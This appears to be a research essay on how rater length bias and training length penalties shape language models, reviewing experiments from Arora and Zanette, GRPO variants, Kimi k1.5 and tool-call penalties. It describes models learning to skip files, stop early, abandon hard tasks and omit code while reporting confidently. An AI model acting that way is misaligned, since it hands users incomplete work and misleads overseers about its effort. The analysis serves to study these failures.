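These correlations can't fully show whether raters like length itself or what the extra words contain. In Chen's data, people judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, and sometimes they were presumably right. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) describes a case where raters who favored longer answers were probably wrong. In paired comparisons of clinical answers, the winners were systematically longer, but higher preference scores were associated with worse results on the criteria that matter for safety.

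### How a small bias grows in training

A slight tilt in raters' choices can have a large effect once a reward model has learned it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of preferences and then used each to train a language model with seven billion parameters. (The lead author is Prasann Singhal, not the Aditya Singhal of Amazon whom Nolan interviewed.)

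| Preference data | Who or what chose | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average output before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens |
| RLCD | Synthetic preferences | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens |

On WebGPT, human raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the trained model's outputs more than doubled in length. The researchers traced this to how the reward model learned. It had low confidence on most pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. When they compared outputs of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 53% on Stack.

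They also dropped the learned reward and rewarded the model only for getting close to a target length. This version won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT against the model before reinforcement learning, and the version trained on the learned reward won 58%. Language models stood in for human judges, and they may favour length themselves. Such a bias can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight samples from the original model won only 48%, although these samples were longer than the outputs of the model trained for length.

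In these experiments, training on ordinary preference data made the models write more. The experiments are now three years old and used small models, but they directly tested the second step of the hypothesis.

### Evaluation at equal length

Wordy models can also rank higher on leaderboards, which gives developers a reason to correct for length when they compare models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against a baseline's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

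Their correction fits the judge's preferences with a Bradley-Terry model that has extra terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{sd}} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's overall strength, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the model and the baseline, sd is the standard deviation of the difference in their lengths, and the last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length counts for less. After fitting the formula, the researchers recalculated the win rate with the length term set to zero, as if both answers were equally long. The range of win rates from concise to detailed shrank to 41.9–51.6%. LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, added length and formatting to its analysis of human votes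 in much the same way.

Correcting for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). If people had favored length as much as AlpacaEval's automatic judge, GPT-4 Turbo, the correction should have lowered the correlation. The human preference for length is therefore probably weaker than the judge's.

Length control can hide low effort. If a model shortens its answers on exactly the tasks it does badly, the regression could attribute the bad results to length, and setting the length term to zero would then remove their effect from the model's score. Dubois and colleagues anticipated this exploit and limited the length coefficient so that the regression would attribute most of the bad results to the model. A developer who corrects for length without such a limit could end up favouring a model that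 gives up early.

AlpacaEval results show that the length of an answer reveals little about whether the model omitted work. The benchmark's baseline was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which users were calling lazy, but its answers were on average 1.8 times as long as those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Where people prefer less

Programmers are the main exception. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) took 500 coding conversations from Chatbot Arena and had a language model mark which of the two answers in each was stronger on a list of criteria. They then fitted one regression to the human votes and others to the choices of 13 automatic judges. The humans preferred shorter explanations of code, while the judges preferred longer ones. This is the best evidence for the brevity hypothesis in a setting close to coding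 agents, but it concerns only the explanations, and programmers who want those kept short may still want the code written out in full.

Expert raters favour longer answers, but less strongly than non-experts do. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly raters' choices were associated with the wordier answer, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 conversations, the two sets of expert judgements scored 0.30 and 0.32, and both non-expert sets scored 0.37. GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same pairs, scored 0.38.

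How much raters favor length also depends on the task. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), people prefer simple explanations for simple events. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. Votes for shorter answers are common enough that *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from them. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, and the human voter chose the shorter one. Reward models that have learned to favor length should fail on these pairs.

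Replacing human raters with language models would probably strengthen the push towards length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2025) also describes a notable bias towards longer responses in language-model judges.

### The two-step account

Aditya Singhal told Nolan that raters favoured long answers because they looked thorough, and that developers then pushed for shorter ones to cut costs. If developers push too far, Singhal says, models quietly do less than users asked.

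There is good evidence that raters in most chat settings favour length, and training on their preferences made models wordier in experiments from 2023. Findeis and colleagues later found that the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that competed on Chatbot Arena in 2025 was wordier than the public release in almost every comparison. That would make sense if Meta had tuned the experimental version for voters, though the comparison doesn't show why the two differed.

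The second step claims that developers push for brevity and that they push too far. The first claim is easy to support. Developers usually charge for commercial models by the token, so wordy answers cost more, and some developers have described how they counter wordiness. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent trained models on open-ended tasks with a reward model fitted to human preferences. The answers kept getting longer, but the reasoning before them did not. The team added a penalty for long answers, especially those much longer than the reasoning before them.

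But the Tencent team wanted its models to think more, and it reports that the penalty helped. Penalizing length can therefore reduce padding without reducing the work a model does. The penalty can also be too weak. When Prasann Singhal's team added a length penalty in 2023, training failed on two of the three datasets, and on the third the outputs were still longer than before reinforcement learning.

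There is evidence that attempts to remove length bias have overcorrected in some newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and the correct one padded to about 480. If a model scored only correctness, padding would not change how often it ranked the correct answer above the wrong one. The oldest model ranked the correct answer higher much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did so less often, so padding sometimes made a correct answer lose to a wrong one.

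This is overcorrection, but perhaps a limited one. Penalizing padding is reasonable, and is a mistake only when it makes a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. One of the newer models also still tended to give longer answers higher rewards on a broader benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and reward.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a reward model's scores, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Without a penalty, training didn't change the model's accuracy or stated confidence. With a penalty, the model gave shorter answers, but it also stated more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

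The experiment shows that pushing a model to be brief can make its answers worse as well as shorter. It doesn't show that the model skips work, since answering a trivia question takes only one fact and involves no files. The evidence closest to a commercial agent is Nolan's report that Anthropic listed an attempt to make the model more concise among the causes of the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026. But Anthropic described those causes as programming issues and did not blame its raters or the model's training.

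Raters' preference for long answers and developers' use of length penalties are also less closely linked than they appear in this explanation. Running a model costs money, so developers would have a reason to shorten its output even if raters hadn't made it wordy. If a length penalty turns out to cause low effort, the raters' preference is only an indirect cause that helps explain why the developer wanted the penalty.

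### What a rater can't see in an agent's run

A rater may see only an agent's final message and, like an automatic grader that checks only surface features, be unable to judge how thoroughly the agent worked. If a thorough agent and one that skipped most of the files write the same confident report, raters prefer each one half the time, and the reward model learns to score them equally.

If skipping files makes the report shorter, a rater who likes brief reports will reward the omission without knowing it. The brevity hypothesis is more plausible for coding agents than for general chat, because the people likely to rate them resemble the programmers in Mittal's data, who preferred short explanations. A rater who likes long reports does little to discourage skipping, though, because an agent can write at length about files it never opened, as the one in Russell's example did.

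Scale AI's data include a rough parallel. Its users voted on versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, the extra reasoning a model does before it answers. Thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 ranked lower overall with it (1,067 points) than without it (1,094). Extra work seems to win votes only when it visibly improves the answer. But users also tended to favour answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. If people judge agents in the same way, a long run might impress them even when they can't see what the agent did.

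None of these preference studies tests whether raters reward agents for doing less work, because their raters compared answers and not runs. A researcher could test this using final reports from runs where the files the agent opened are known, varying the length of the report independently of the number of files. Half of the raters would see only the reports, and the other half would also see the list of opened files. If only the raters with the list favoured runs that opened more files, the problem would be that raters can't see how much the agent did from the report alone. If the raters without the list favoured short reports regardless of how many files the agent opened, they would be rewarding brevity itself.

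Asking raters about length separately from overall preference would also help. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) does this for chat, with a five-point scale that compares an answer's length with what the prompt calls for. A wrong answer can still count as succinct on this scale. Ratings alone can't show whether a model that learns to write less also learns to do less, so someone would still have to train an agent on the raters' choices and count the files it opens.

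## How a length penalty changes what is rewarded: Arora and Zanette's method

In published experiments, a mild length penalty often removes a third or more of a model's tokens with little loss of accuracy. But the same penalty can give a less reliable shortcut more reward than a careful method, even if the penalty applies only to correct answers. Most of these experiments used mathematics problems. The few on agents measured whether the final answer was right, and an agent can get the answer right without doing all the work.

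### Why developers charge for length

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) argue for shortening this text because it costs money, makes users wait, and uses energy. The computation grows faster than the length, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Even a large company may have to run its service at a loss to match a competitor's price. Long answers also slow down training, since the model has to generate every rollout before it can be trained on it.

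Some of the text is clearly unnecessary. When Arora and Zanette asked an open seven-billion-parameter model what 1+1 is, it wrote more than a page, covering apples, number lines, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms, before answering 2.

Bengio told Nolan that developers train models to save compute, which fits these incentives. He added that implicit goals like this one can contradict the user's instructions. A length penalty would be such a goal, since it affects every answer even though users don't ask for it.

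### The method step by step

Arora and Zanette changed only the reward in an otherwise standard training run:

1. The model writes eight answers to each problem.
2. A program compares each final result with the known solution and marks it right or wrong.
3. The program takes the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers, and works out how many standard deviations each right answer is above or below the mean. This is its standardised length, $z$.
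4. Each answer receives the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z=\frac{\text{length}-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

5. Training compares each reward with the average of the other seven, and makes answers that beat this average more likely.

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89. Every wrong answer gets 0. The formula compares the lengths of answers to the same problem, so it doesn't penalise an answer just because the problem was hard and needed a long one.

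Arora and Zanette trained two open reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 math problems. The runs took only 100 steps, or about 20 hours. After training, the larger model used 65% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. It used 37% fewer tokens on the harder MATH500 and lost 2.2 points, and used 16% fewer on the AIME 2024 competition and lost 3.3 points.

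The smaller model's results show what happens as the penalty gets stronger:

| Penalty | GSM8K: tokens, accuracy | MATH500: tokens, accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 705, 79.7% | 5,278, 83.3% | 15,476, 32.0% |
| α = 0 | 1,108, 85.9% | 3,077, 84.0% | 11,083, 28.7% |
| α = 0.1 | 788, 84.0% | 2,536, 81.9% | 10,552, 29.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 300, 78.4% | 2,105, 79.0% | 9,459, 31.6% |
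| α = 0.4 | 149, 73.0% | 1,395, 74.9% | 6,945, 24.6% |

The fair baseline for the penalized models is the model trained with α = 0, because training without a penalty had already raised accuracy on GSM8K. Compared with that baseline, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 12.9 points on GSM8K and 9.1 on MATH500. The AIME figures are noisier, since that test has only 30 problems.

Answers to the two harder sets also got much shorter at α = 0, with no length penalty. Arora and Zanette traced this to their training software, which divided each answer's contribution by its length and so reinforced each token of a short correct answer more strongly. When they removed the division, training no longer changed the length, so a developer who leaves it in can train a model to be brief without meaning to.

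### When a shortcut earns more

Under this formula, every correct answer, however long, scores above every wrong one. A careful method still may not score above a careless one, because a model can't guarantee a correct answer. Its methods succeed more or less often, and training strengthens those with the highest average reward.

Suppose a model has two ways of solving a certain kind of problem. The careful method is right 90% of the time, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than average. The shortcut is right 80% of the time, and its answers are one standard deviation shorter. Their average rewards are

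$$R_{\text{careful}} = 0.9\,(1-0.731\,\alpha), \qquad R_{\text{shortcut}} = 0.8\,(1-0.269\,\alpha).$$

The two methods earn the same reward when α is about 0.23, and above that the shortcut earns more. At α = 0.4 the careful method earns 0.64 and the shortcut 0.71, so training pushes the model towards the shortcut, which is wrong twice as often.

Penalising only correct answers barely helps the careful method. If the formula subtracted the same penalty from wrong answers too, the shortcut would start to score higher at α = 0.22 instead of 0.23. The careful method is right more often, but it receives the higher penalty nearly every time it is right.

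The penalty takes away at most a fraction α of a correct answer's reward, so a shortcut that gives up more than that fraction of the careful method's accuracy always has a lower expected reward than the careful method. But this limit applies to one comparison at a time. Because $z$ measures length against the model's current answers, the length of a shortcut that becomes normal also becomes the new average, and an even shorter method can then beat it in the same way.

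Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty doesn't reduce accuracy in an idealised setting. The proof assumes that the model can learn a separate best answer for every problem and can produce at least one correct answer to each. The best policy is then to give the shortest correct answer every time. Nothing is uncertain in this setting, because each answer to a problem is either right or wrong and the model can learn which. On a new problem, it is uncertain in advance whether the shortcut will work, so the proof doesn't cover the example above.

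A weak grader makes the problem much worse. Suppose a careful review reads all 80 files and passes the grader 90% of the time, while a shortcut reads 11 files and passes 89% of the time. The shortcut then earns more reward once α exceeds about 0.02.

### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

Arora and Zanette's training compares each reward with the average of the others and stops there. GRPO, the algorithm that most work on length penalties uses, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

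$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

$A_i$ is the attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, most of the spread in rewards comes from correctness, and a small length penalty hardly matters. But if all the answers are right, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies even a small difference.

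If the rewards in such a group are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$. The shortest answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, whatever the value of α. A correct answer to a problem that the model solves half the time has an advantage of only about 1. So GRPO can reward being brief on an easy problem more strongly than being right on a harder one. When Arora and Zanette added division by the standard deviation to their own method, length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

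Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated such collapses in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* by training a small Qwen3 model with GRPO for 1,200 steps. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500 problems with an average of 5,553 tokens. Every run gave correct answers a bonus for brevity, and three runs also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length. Those three all collapsed, even when the length term for wrong answers had a weight of only 0.01. Of the two runs with only the bonus, one ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens and the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591.

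Lee and colleagues conclude that length penalties on wrong answers are the main cause of collapse. The evidence is weak, because all three runs with these penalties collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without them. Their reward formula also gives long wrong answers slightly more than short ones, while their explanation assumes the opposite. All five runs included a bonus for short correct answers, which may have caused all four collapses. Their repair keeps that bonus but reduces it whenever accuracy falls, and compares each answer's length with a running average for recent correct answers. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with about the same accuracy as before training.

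### Training that tilts towards easy problems

The simplest length penalty gives no reward to any answer that runs past a limit. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied this penalty to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 4,000 tokens. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they were too long. Such groups give GRPO no training signal, so the model learned mainly from problems it could already solve briefly rather than from hard ones.

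Later in training, the model got all 16 answers right on about 40% of the problems, most of them easy. Liu and colleagues think the dominance of these problems explains why the model settled at about 2,000 tokens, half its limit. This resembles agents stopping early.

They made three changes. First, they discarded problems on which all 16 answers scored the same and drew new ones until the batch was full. Second, they divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. Third, they let a single update raise the probability of rare tokens by more than usual. The usual limit had mostly affected words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses when it starts to recheck its work or try another approach. With all three changes, answers became more than 70% shorter and the model recovered all of its lost accuracy.

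Liu and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm, not the penalty, caused the loss. This is good evidence that length penalties don't have to make a model worse at mathematics. It doesn't show how many developers had made such changes to their own training.

### The penalty in Kimi k1.5 and the three gates of Short-RL

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, disclosed the length reward that it used for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in 2025. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After Youre Right*, restate it. If the shortest and longest answers to a problem have lengths $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$, then an answer of length $l_i$ has the length score

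$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{l_i - l_{\min}}{l_{\max}-l_{\min}}.$$

Training adds this score to the reward of a correct answer, which gains 0.5 if it is the shortest and loses 0.5 if it is the longest. For wrong answers, it adds the score only when it is negative, so long wrong answers lose up to 0.5 and short ones lose nothing. On problems that the model can't solve, this rewards giving up early. Arora and Zanette's formula doesn't have this effect, because every wrong answer scores zero. In an agent, a penalty like Kimi's could teach the model to abandon difficult tasks.

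Moonshot used the length reward only late in training, noting that it could do harm earlier. Yuan and colleagues used it from the start on a 7-billion-parameter model learning logic puzzles. The model's answers soon became very short, and its accuracy became unstable or fell. They argue that the penalty stopped the model from exploring longer approaches before it had learned which ones worked. The makers of Light-R1, another reasoning model, seem to have had the same worry. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), they limited their reward for short correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

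Yuan and colleagues' own method, Short-RL, puts three gates in front of the penalty. It applies only:

- to correct answers;
- to answers longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set margin, which was 200 tokens for the puzzles;
- while the model's accuracy is within a set distance of its best so far, which was 5 points for the puzzles.

The puzzles involved between two and eight people, and more people made them harder.

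| Reward | Accuracy, two people | Accuracy, eight people | Average accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 82% | 70% | 79% | 2,632 |
| Kimi's length reward, applied late | 84% | 76% | 82% | 763 |
| Standardised length penalty, α = 0.05 | 76% | 51% | 68% | 843 |
| Short-RL | 97% | 87% | 93% | 535 |

The late penalty removed 71% of the tokens and accuracy still rose slightly, so the timing matters a good deal. The third row is Arora and Zanette's formula, which lowered accuracy by 6 points on the easiest puzzles and 19 on the hardest. It also lowered average accuracy from 47.2% to 35.5% at α = 0.10 in one of Yuan's mathematics experiments.

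That is a much larger loss than Arora and Zanette reported at the same penalty strength. Yuan and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, though they tried four values of α in each setting. If their training divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, that alone could explain much of the loss.

### Whether hard or easy problems suffer more

A fixed penalty per token takes more from long answers than from short ones, and hard problems need long answers. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call this a mismatch between penalty and difficulty in *Think Dense, Not Long*. They also describe a second problem, which arises in groups that contain wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus a small penalty per token, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, with those 4 averaging 8,000 tokens. The average penalty across all 16 answers is then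 equal to the penalty for only 2,000 tokens, so GRPO treats a correct answer of typical length as 6,000 tokens too long.

This extra penalty is the same for all four correct answers, so it doesn't change which of them earns the most reward. But it reduces the advantage of correct answers over incorrect ones, and the reduction is largest on problems the model rarely solves.

Their repair compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other and multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that were correct. A problem that the model solves one time in ten gets a tenth of the full penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems and tested it on problems of different difficulty:

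| Training | GSM8K: tokens, accuracy | AIME 2025: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,921, 85.1% | 11,202, 25.0% |
| Fixed charge per token | 421, 76.1% | 10,160, 23.3% |
| Charge scaled by success rate | 1,211, 85.0% | 9,616, 26.5% |

The repair worked, but the results don't fit the mismatch argument very well. The fixed penalty lowered scores by 9 points on the school problems and by less than 2 on the competition problems. Arora and Zanette's smaller model also lost more points on GSM8K than on AIME, though in Yuan's puzzles performance fell most on the hardest ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may partly explain the larger loss on the school problems. Peng and colleagues used this division with the fixed penalty but not in the run without a penalty. Groups in which every answer is correct are most common on easy problems, and in those groups the division magnifies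 the penalty.

For agents, damage to easy work may matter more than damage to hard work, since opening the twelfth file isn't difficult.

### When shorter answers are better

A short derivation in *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) suggests that any fixed penalty makes a model stop too soon. Let accuracy rise with length $L$ until it levels off at $L^\star$, and let each token cost λ. The length with the highest reward satisfies

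$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}(L)}{dL} = \lambda.$$

Since λ is positive, accuracy is still rising at this length, so the model stops before $L^\star$. The proposed fix is to start training with a length bonus and gradually turn it into a penalty.

The derivation describes the best length under a penalty, but a model trained without a penalty may not settle at its most accurate length either. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with penalties of different strengths. On many of the tests, accuracy rose with length up to an intermediate point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems with the best penalty, using about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% with no penalty, using more than 12,000. One of the models showed the same pattern on two programming benchmarks. For another model,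 Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty did about as well as training with the best one.

To find out why, Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual answers varied more, so any single attempt was more likely to be wrong.

A length penalty can therefore remove harmful text at first and useful work only later. The best penalty strength differed between models and methods, so a setting that helps on one kind of task may be too strong for another. All of these models were trained and tested on similar problems, so the results don't show how the same penalty affects other kinds of work.

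### Charging agents for tool calls

Tool calls use much of an agent's budget, and each result stays in the context, so the model must process it again on every later turn. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine or a code interpreter. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of calls grows. This cut tool calls by up to 68.3%, with comparable accuracy.

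In one version of the method, an attempt with $m$ calls has the factor

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right),$$

where a larger constant $c$ makes the penalty more lenient. The factor is 1 with no calls and approaches 0 as calls increase. That may be reasonable for questions that need a few searches, but it would be a poor fit for the 80 files. With $c = 10$ and one call per file, a perfect review would earn 0.09, and an 11-file review would earn 0.47 if the grader accepted it. Skipping 69 files would pay off even if the grader caught it almost four times out of five.

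The version for GRPO compares each attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest calls. This is safer with a strict grader, because even the shortest correct attempt has to cover all the files. But if a lax grader accepts one 11-file review, that review becomes the standard, and thorough reviews count as wasteful. Wang and colleagues also allow the lowest count to carry over to later rounds, so one lucky pass could affect the rest of training.

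Later tests of this method had mixed results. Adding the efficiency term to *ToolSciVer* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims against figures and tables, raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks and cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% drop in accuracy with Wang's method, though the methods it compares had different call limits.

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method on newer Qwen3.5 models. On GAIA, a benchmark of long questions that require several tools, the 27-billion-parameter model made about half as many tool calls as before and did equally well. When training continued past step 300, it almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. The 4-billion-parameter model didn't collapse during training, but it lost accuracy on simpler questions that typically require two pieces of information.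 On one set of these questions, its calls fell from 3.09 to 1.51 per question and its accuracy fell from 66% to 52%.

The proposed fixes make the penalty for using a tool depend on whether the tool was necessary. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) turns tools off in some attempts so training can compare results with and without them. In *Beacon* (2026), a correct answer that used code gets less reward than a correct answer that didn't, but it gets the full reward if no attempt without code was correct.

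### Whether anyone measured completeness

In nearly all of these experiments, the task was to find one answer that a program could check. Arora and Zanette measured accuracy and tokens. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, tool calls and "tool productivity", which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. An agent can raise its productivity while getting fewer answers right. For example, its score rises from 0.4 to 1.0 if it goes from 80 correct answers in 200 calls to 60 correct answers in 60 calls.

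Ye and colleagues came closest to putting completeness into the reward. Before training, they used a language model to estimate how many calls each task needed and to list the evidence that a solution should gather. The cost of an attempt is

$$u = \frac{\text{calls made, counting repeats twice}}{\text{calls needed}} + (1-\text{share of the evidence found}).$$

An agent that finds half of the evidence with half of the calls has $u = 1$, the same as if it had made all the calls and found all the evidence, so skipping evidence doesn't lower $u$. The reward for a correct answer falls as $u$ rises, and a wrong answer gets partial credit for the evidence the agent found.

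They also trained the model to respond to a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt. On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 8.26 calls per question before this training and answered 40.2% correctly. After training, it averaged 3.42 calls with the low tag and 4.29 with no tag, and answered 39.8% correctly in both cases. The result without a tag is the most relevant here because nobody had told the model to economise. It shows that penalising calls in training can nearly halve the number of calls an agent makes by default.

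Most of the calls that the low setting removed were wasteful. A language model classified 58% of them as repeats and 20% as returning nothing new. It classified 21% as necessary, yet the success rate hardly changed. An agent can evidently skip some of the work that should support an answer and still get the answer right. The evidence term didn't clearly prevent this, since removing it left accuracy about the same and slightly increased the number of calls.

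In the 80-file task, a reward for completeness would have to depend on how many files the agent reviewed. If the grader gave 1/80 of a point for each file reviewed properly, reviewing all of them would still earn the most reward as long as the length penalty was below 0.0125 per file.

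## What a length penalty did to Qwen3-4B outside mathematics

A model that learns to solve mathematics problems briefly may also start to cut corners on unrelated tasks. In early 2026, two researchers ran the most direct test so far of the length-penalty explanation, using Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. After training with a length penalty, the model took a shortcut on a spelling task and left code out of a programming task, though much of its other behaviour stayed the same. Other experiments confirm that models trained to be brief in mathematics also become briefer in other subjects, but they seldom measure whether the models skip any work.

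### The training

The researchers took 2,400 problems from Arora and Zanette's collection and used the same reward, which lowers the score of a correct answer according to its length. Like Arora and Zanette, they didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so training shouldn't have magnified the penalty on easy problems as GRPO can. They trained one copy of the model for 100 steps without a penalty (α = 0) and another for 100 steps at α = 0.4. The most compressed copy had a further 60 steps at α = 0.6, and its output ended up at about 15% of the original length.

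Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition held up, but the check was coarse. Each saved version of the model attempted each of the 30 problems once, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The result rules out a collapse in mathematical ability but not a loss of a few points.

### One spelling mistake in 2,500 tokens

The first task was to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one ("independant"). The original model recited the text word by word, checking each word, and answered correctly in 94 of 100 runs. The copy trained at α = 0.4 answered correctly in 84. In half of its 16 failures, it went through the text a paragraph at a time and reported no mistakes.

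These eight failures account for most of the difference, since the other eight are close to the original model's six. When told to go step by step, the penalised model returned to checking each word. This fits an effort-minimising default well, because the model could still do the fuller work and nobody had told it to save effort.

The drop of 10 points is about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. That would be fairly convincing from a single test, but the researchers looked at many behaviours. In ten independent tests with no real effect, the chance of at least one such result is nearly one in five. All 100 runs also used the same text with the same mistake, so the standard error can't be used to estimate how the model would do on other texts. Lynch's December experiment had the same weakness.

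The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the 94% comes from the model before any reinforcement learning rather than from the copy trained at α = 0. Some of the change could therefore come from the 100 steps of mathematics training itself.

### Why the start of the reasoning matters

The penalised model chose to work paragraph by paragraph at the start of its reasoning, which suggests that the penalty did more than trim wordy sentences. Reciting a 2,500-token text takes at least 2,500 tokens, however brief the model's comments on each word. A model can avoid most of those tokens only by choosing another method before generating them.

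Reinforcement learning can change such a choice because it rewards the whole attempt. The few tokens that settle the method therefore get credit for everything that follows, including the thousands of tokens a shortcut saves. If the shortcut earns more reward on mathematics problems, training makes the model more likely to start with it, and this preference may carry over to tasks where the shortcut works badly.

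Spelling may be such a task. Suppose α = 0.4, the careful method's responses are one standard deviation longer than average, and the paragraph scan's are one standard deviation shorter. At 94% accuracy, the careful method's average reward would be about 0.67, and the scan would have to be right about 75% of the time to match it. If the scan is right less often than that, training on spelling with the same reward would have discouraged it. The scan's accuracy is unknown, because the eight failures don't show how often the model scanned by paragraph and still found the mistake.

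Other work confirms that the opening of a model's reasoning affects its length. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only that word with "First" or "To", and let the model continue from a later point. With the next 199 tokens unchanged, switching to "First" cut a seven-billion-parameter model's remaining reasoning on school mathematics problems from 1,019 tokens to 347, while accuracy went from 94.8% to 94.5%. The first word continued to affect length mainly through a few later positions. Blocking attention from those positions to the first word removed 51–96% of the difference in length between openings.

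The experiment shows that a small early change can be enough, but not that a length penalty works by changing the opening, because these models had no special training for brevity. A bad start is also hard to undo. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first step was wrong, its final answer was likely to be wrong too, though hard problems may cause both errors.

### Methods that only needed copying

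The second task, from Aider's refactoring benchmark, required the model to move a method out of its class and return the complete code. The researchers ran each exercise 50 times with the original model, the copy trained at α = 0 and the most compressed copy. They looked closely at two exercises on which the most compressed copy had become much less accurate.

In both, the model wrote the new function correctly. It then started writing out the class but often stopped just before the place where the extracted method had been. The methods after that point needed no changes, so the model only had to copy them. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered completely.

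The recovery is good evidence that the model was able to write out the rest of the class, because it did so when it had a change to make there. It also suggests that where the model stopped depended on where the remaining changes were. A simple rule, such as stopping after the last edit, would fit the results if the method that needed editing came near the end. An experimenter could test this by putting the last necessary edit in the middle of the class and counting how many later methods the model copies.

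In the mathematics training, the penalty mostly shortened the model's reasoning, since final answers to math problems are usually brief. In the refactoring task, the model shortened the answer itself. If the penalty caused this, the habit of shortening spread from reasoning, which the user may never read, to the code the user asked for.

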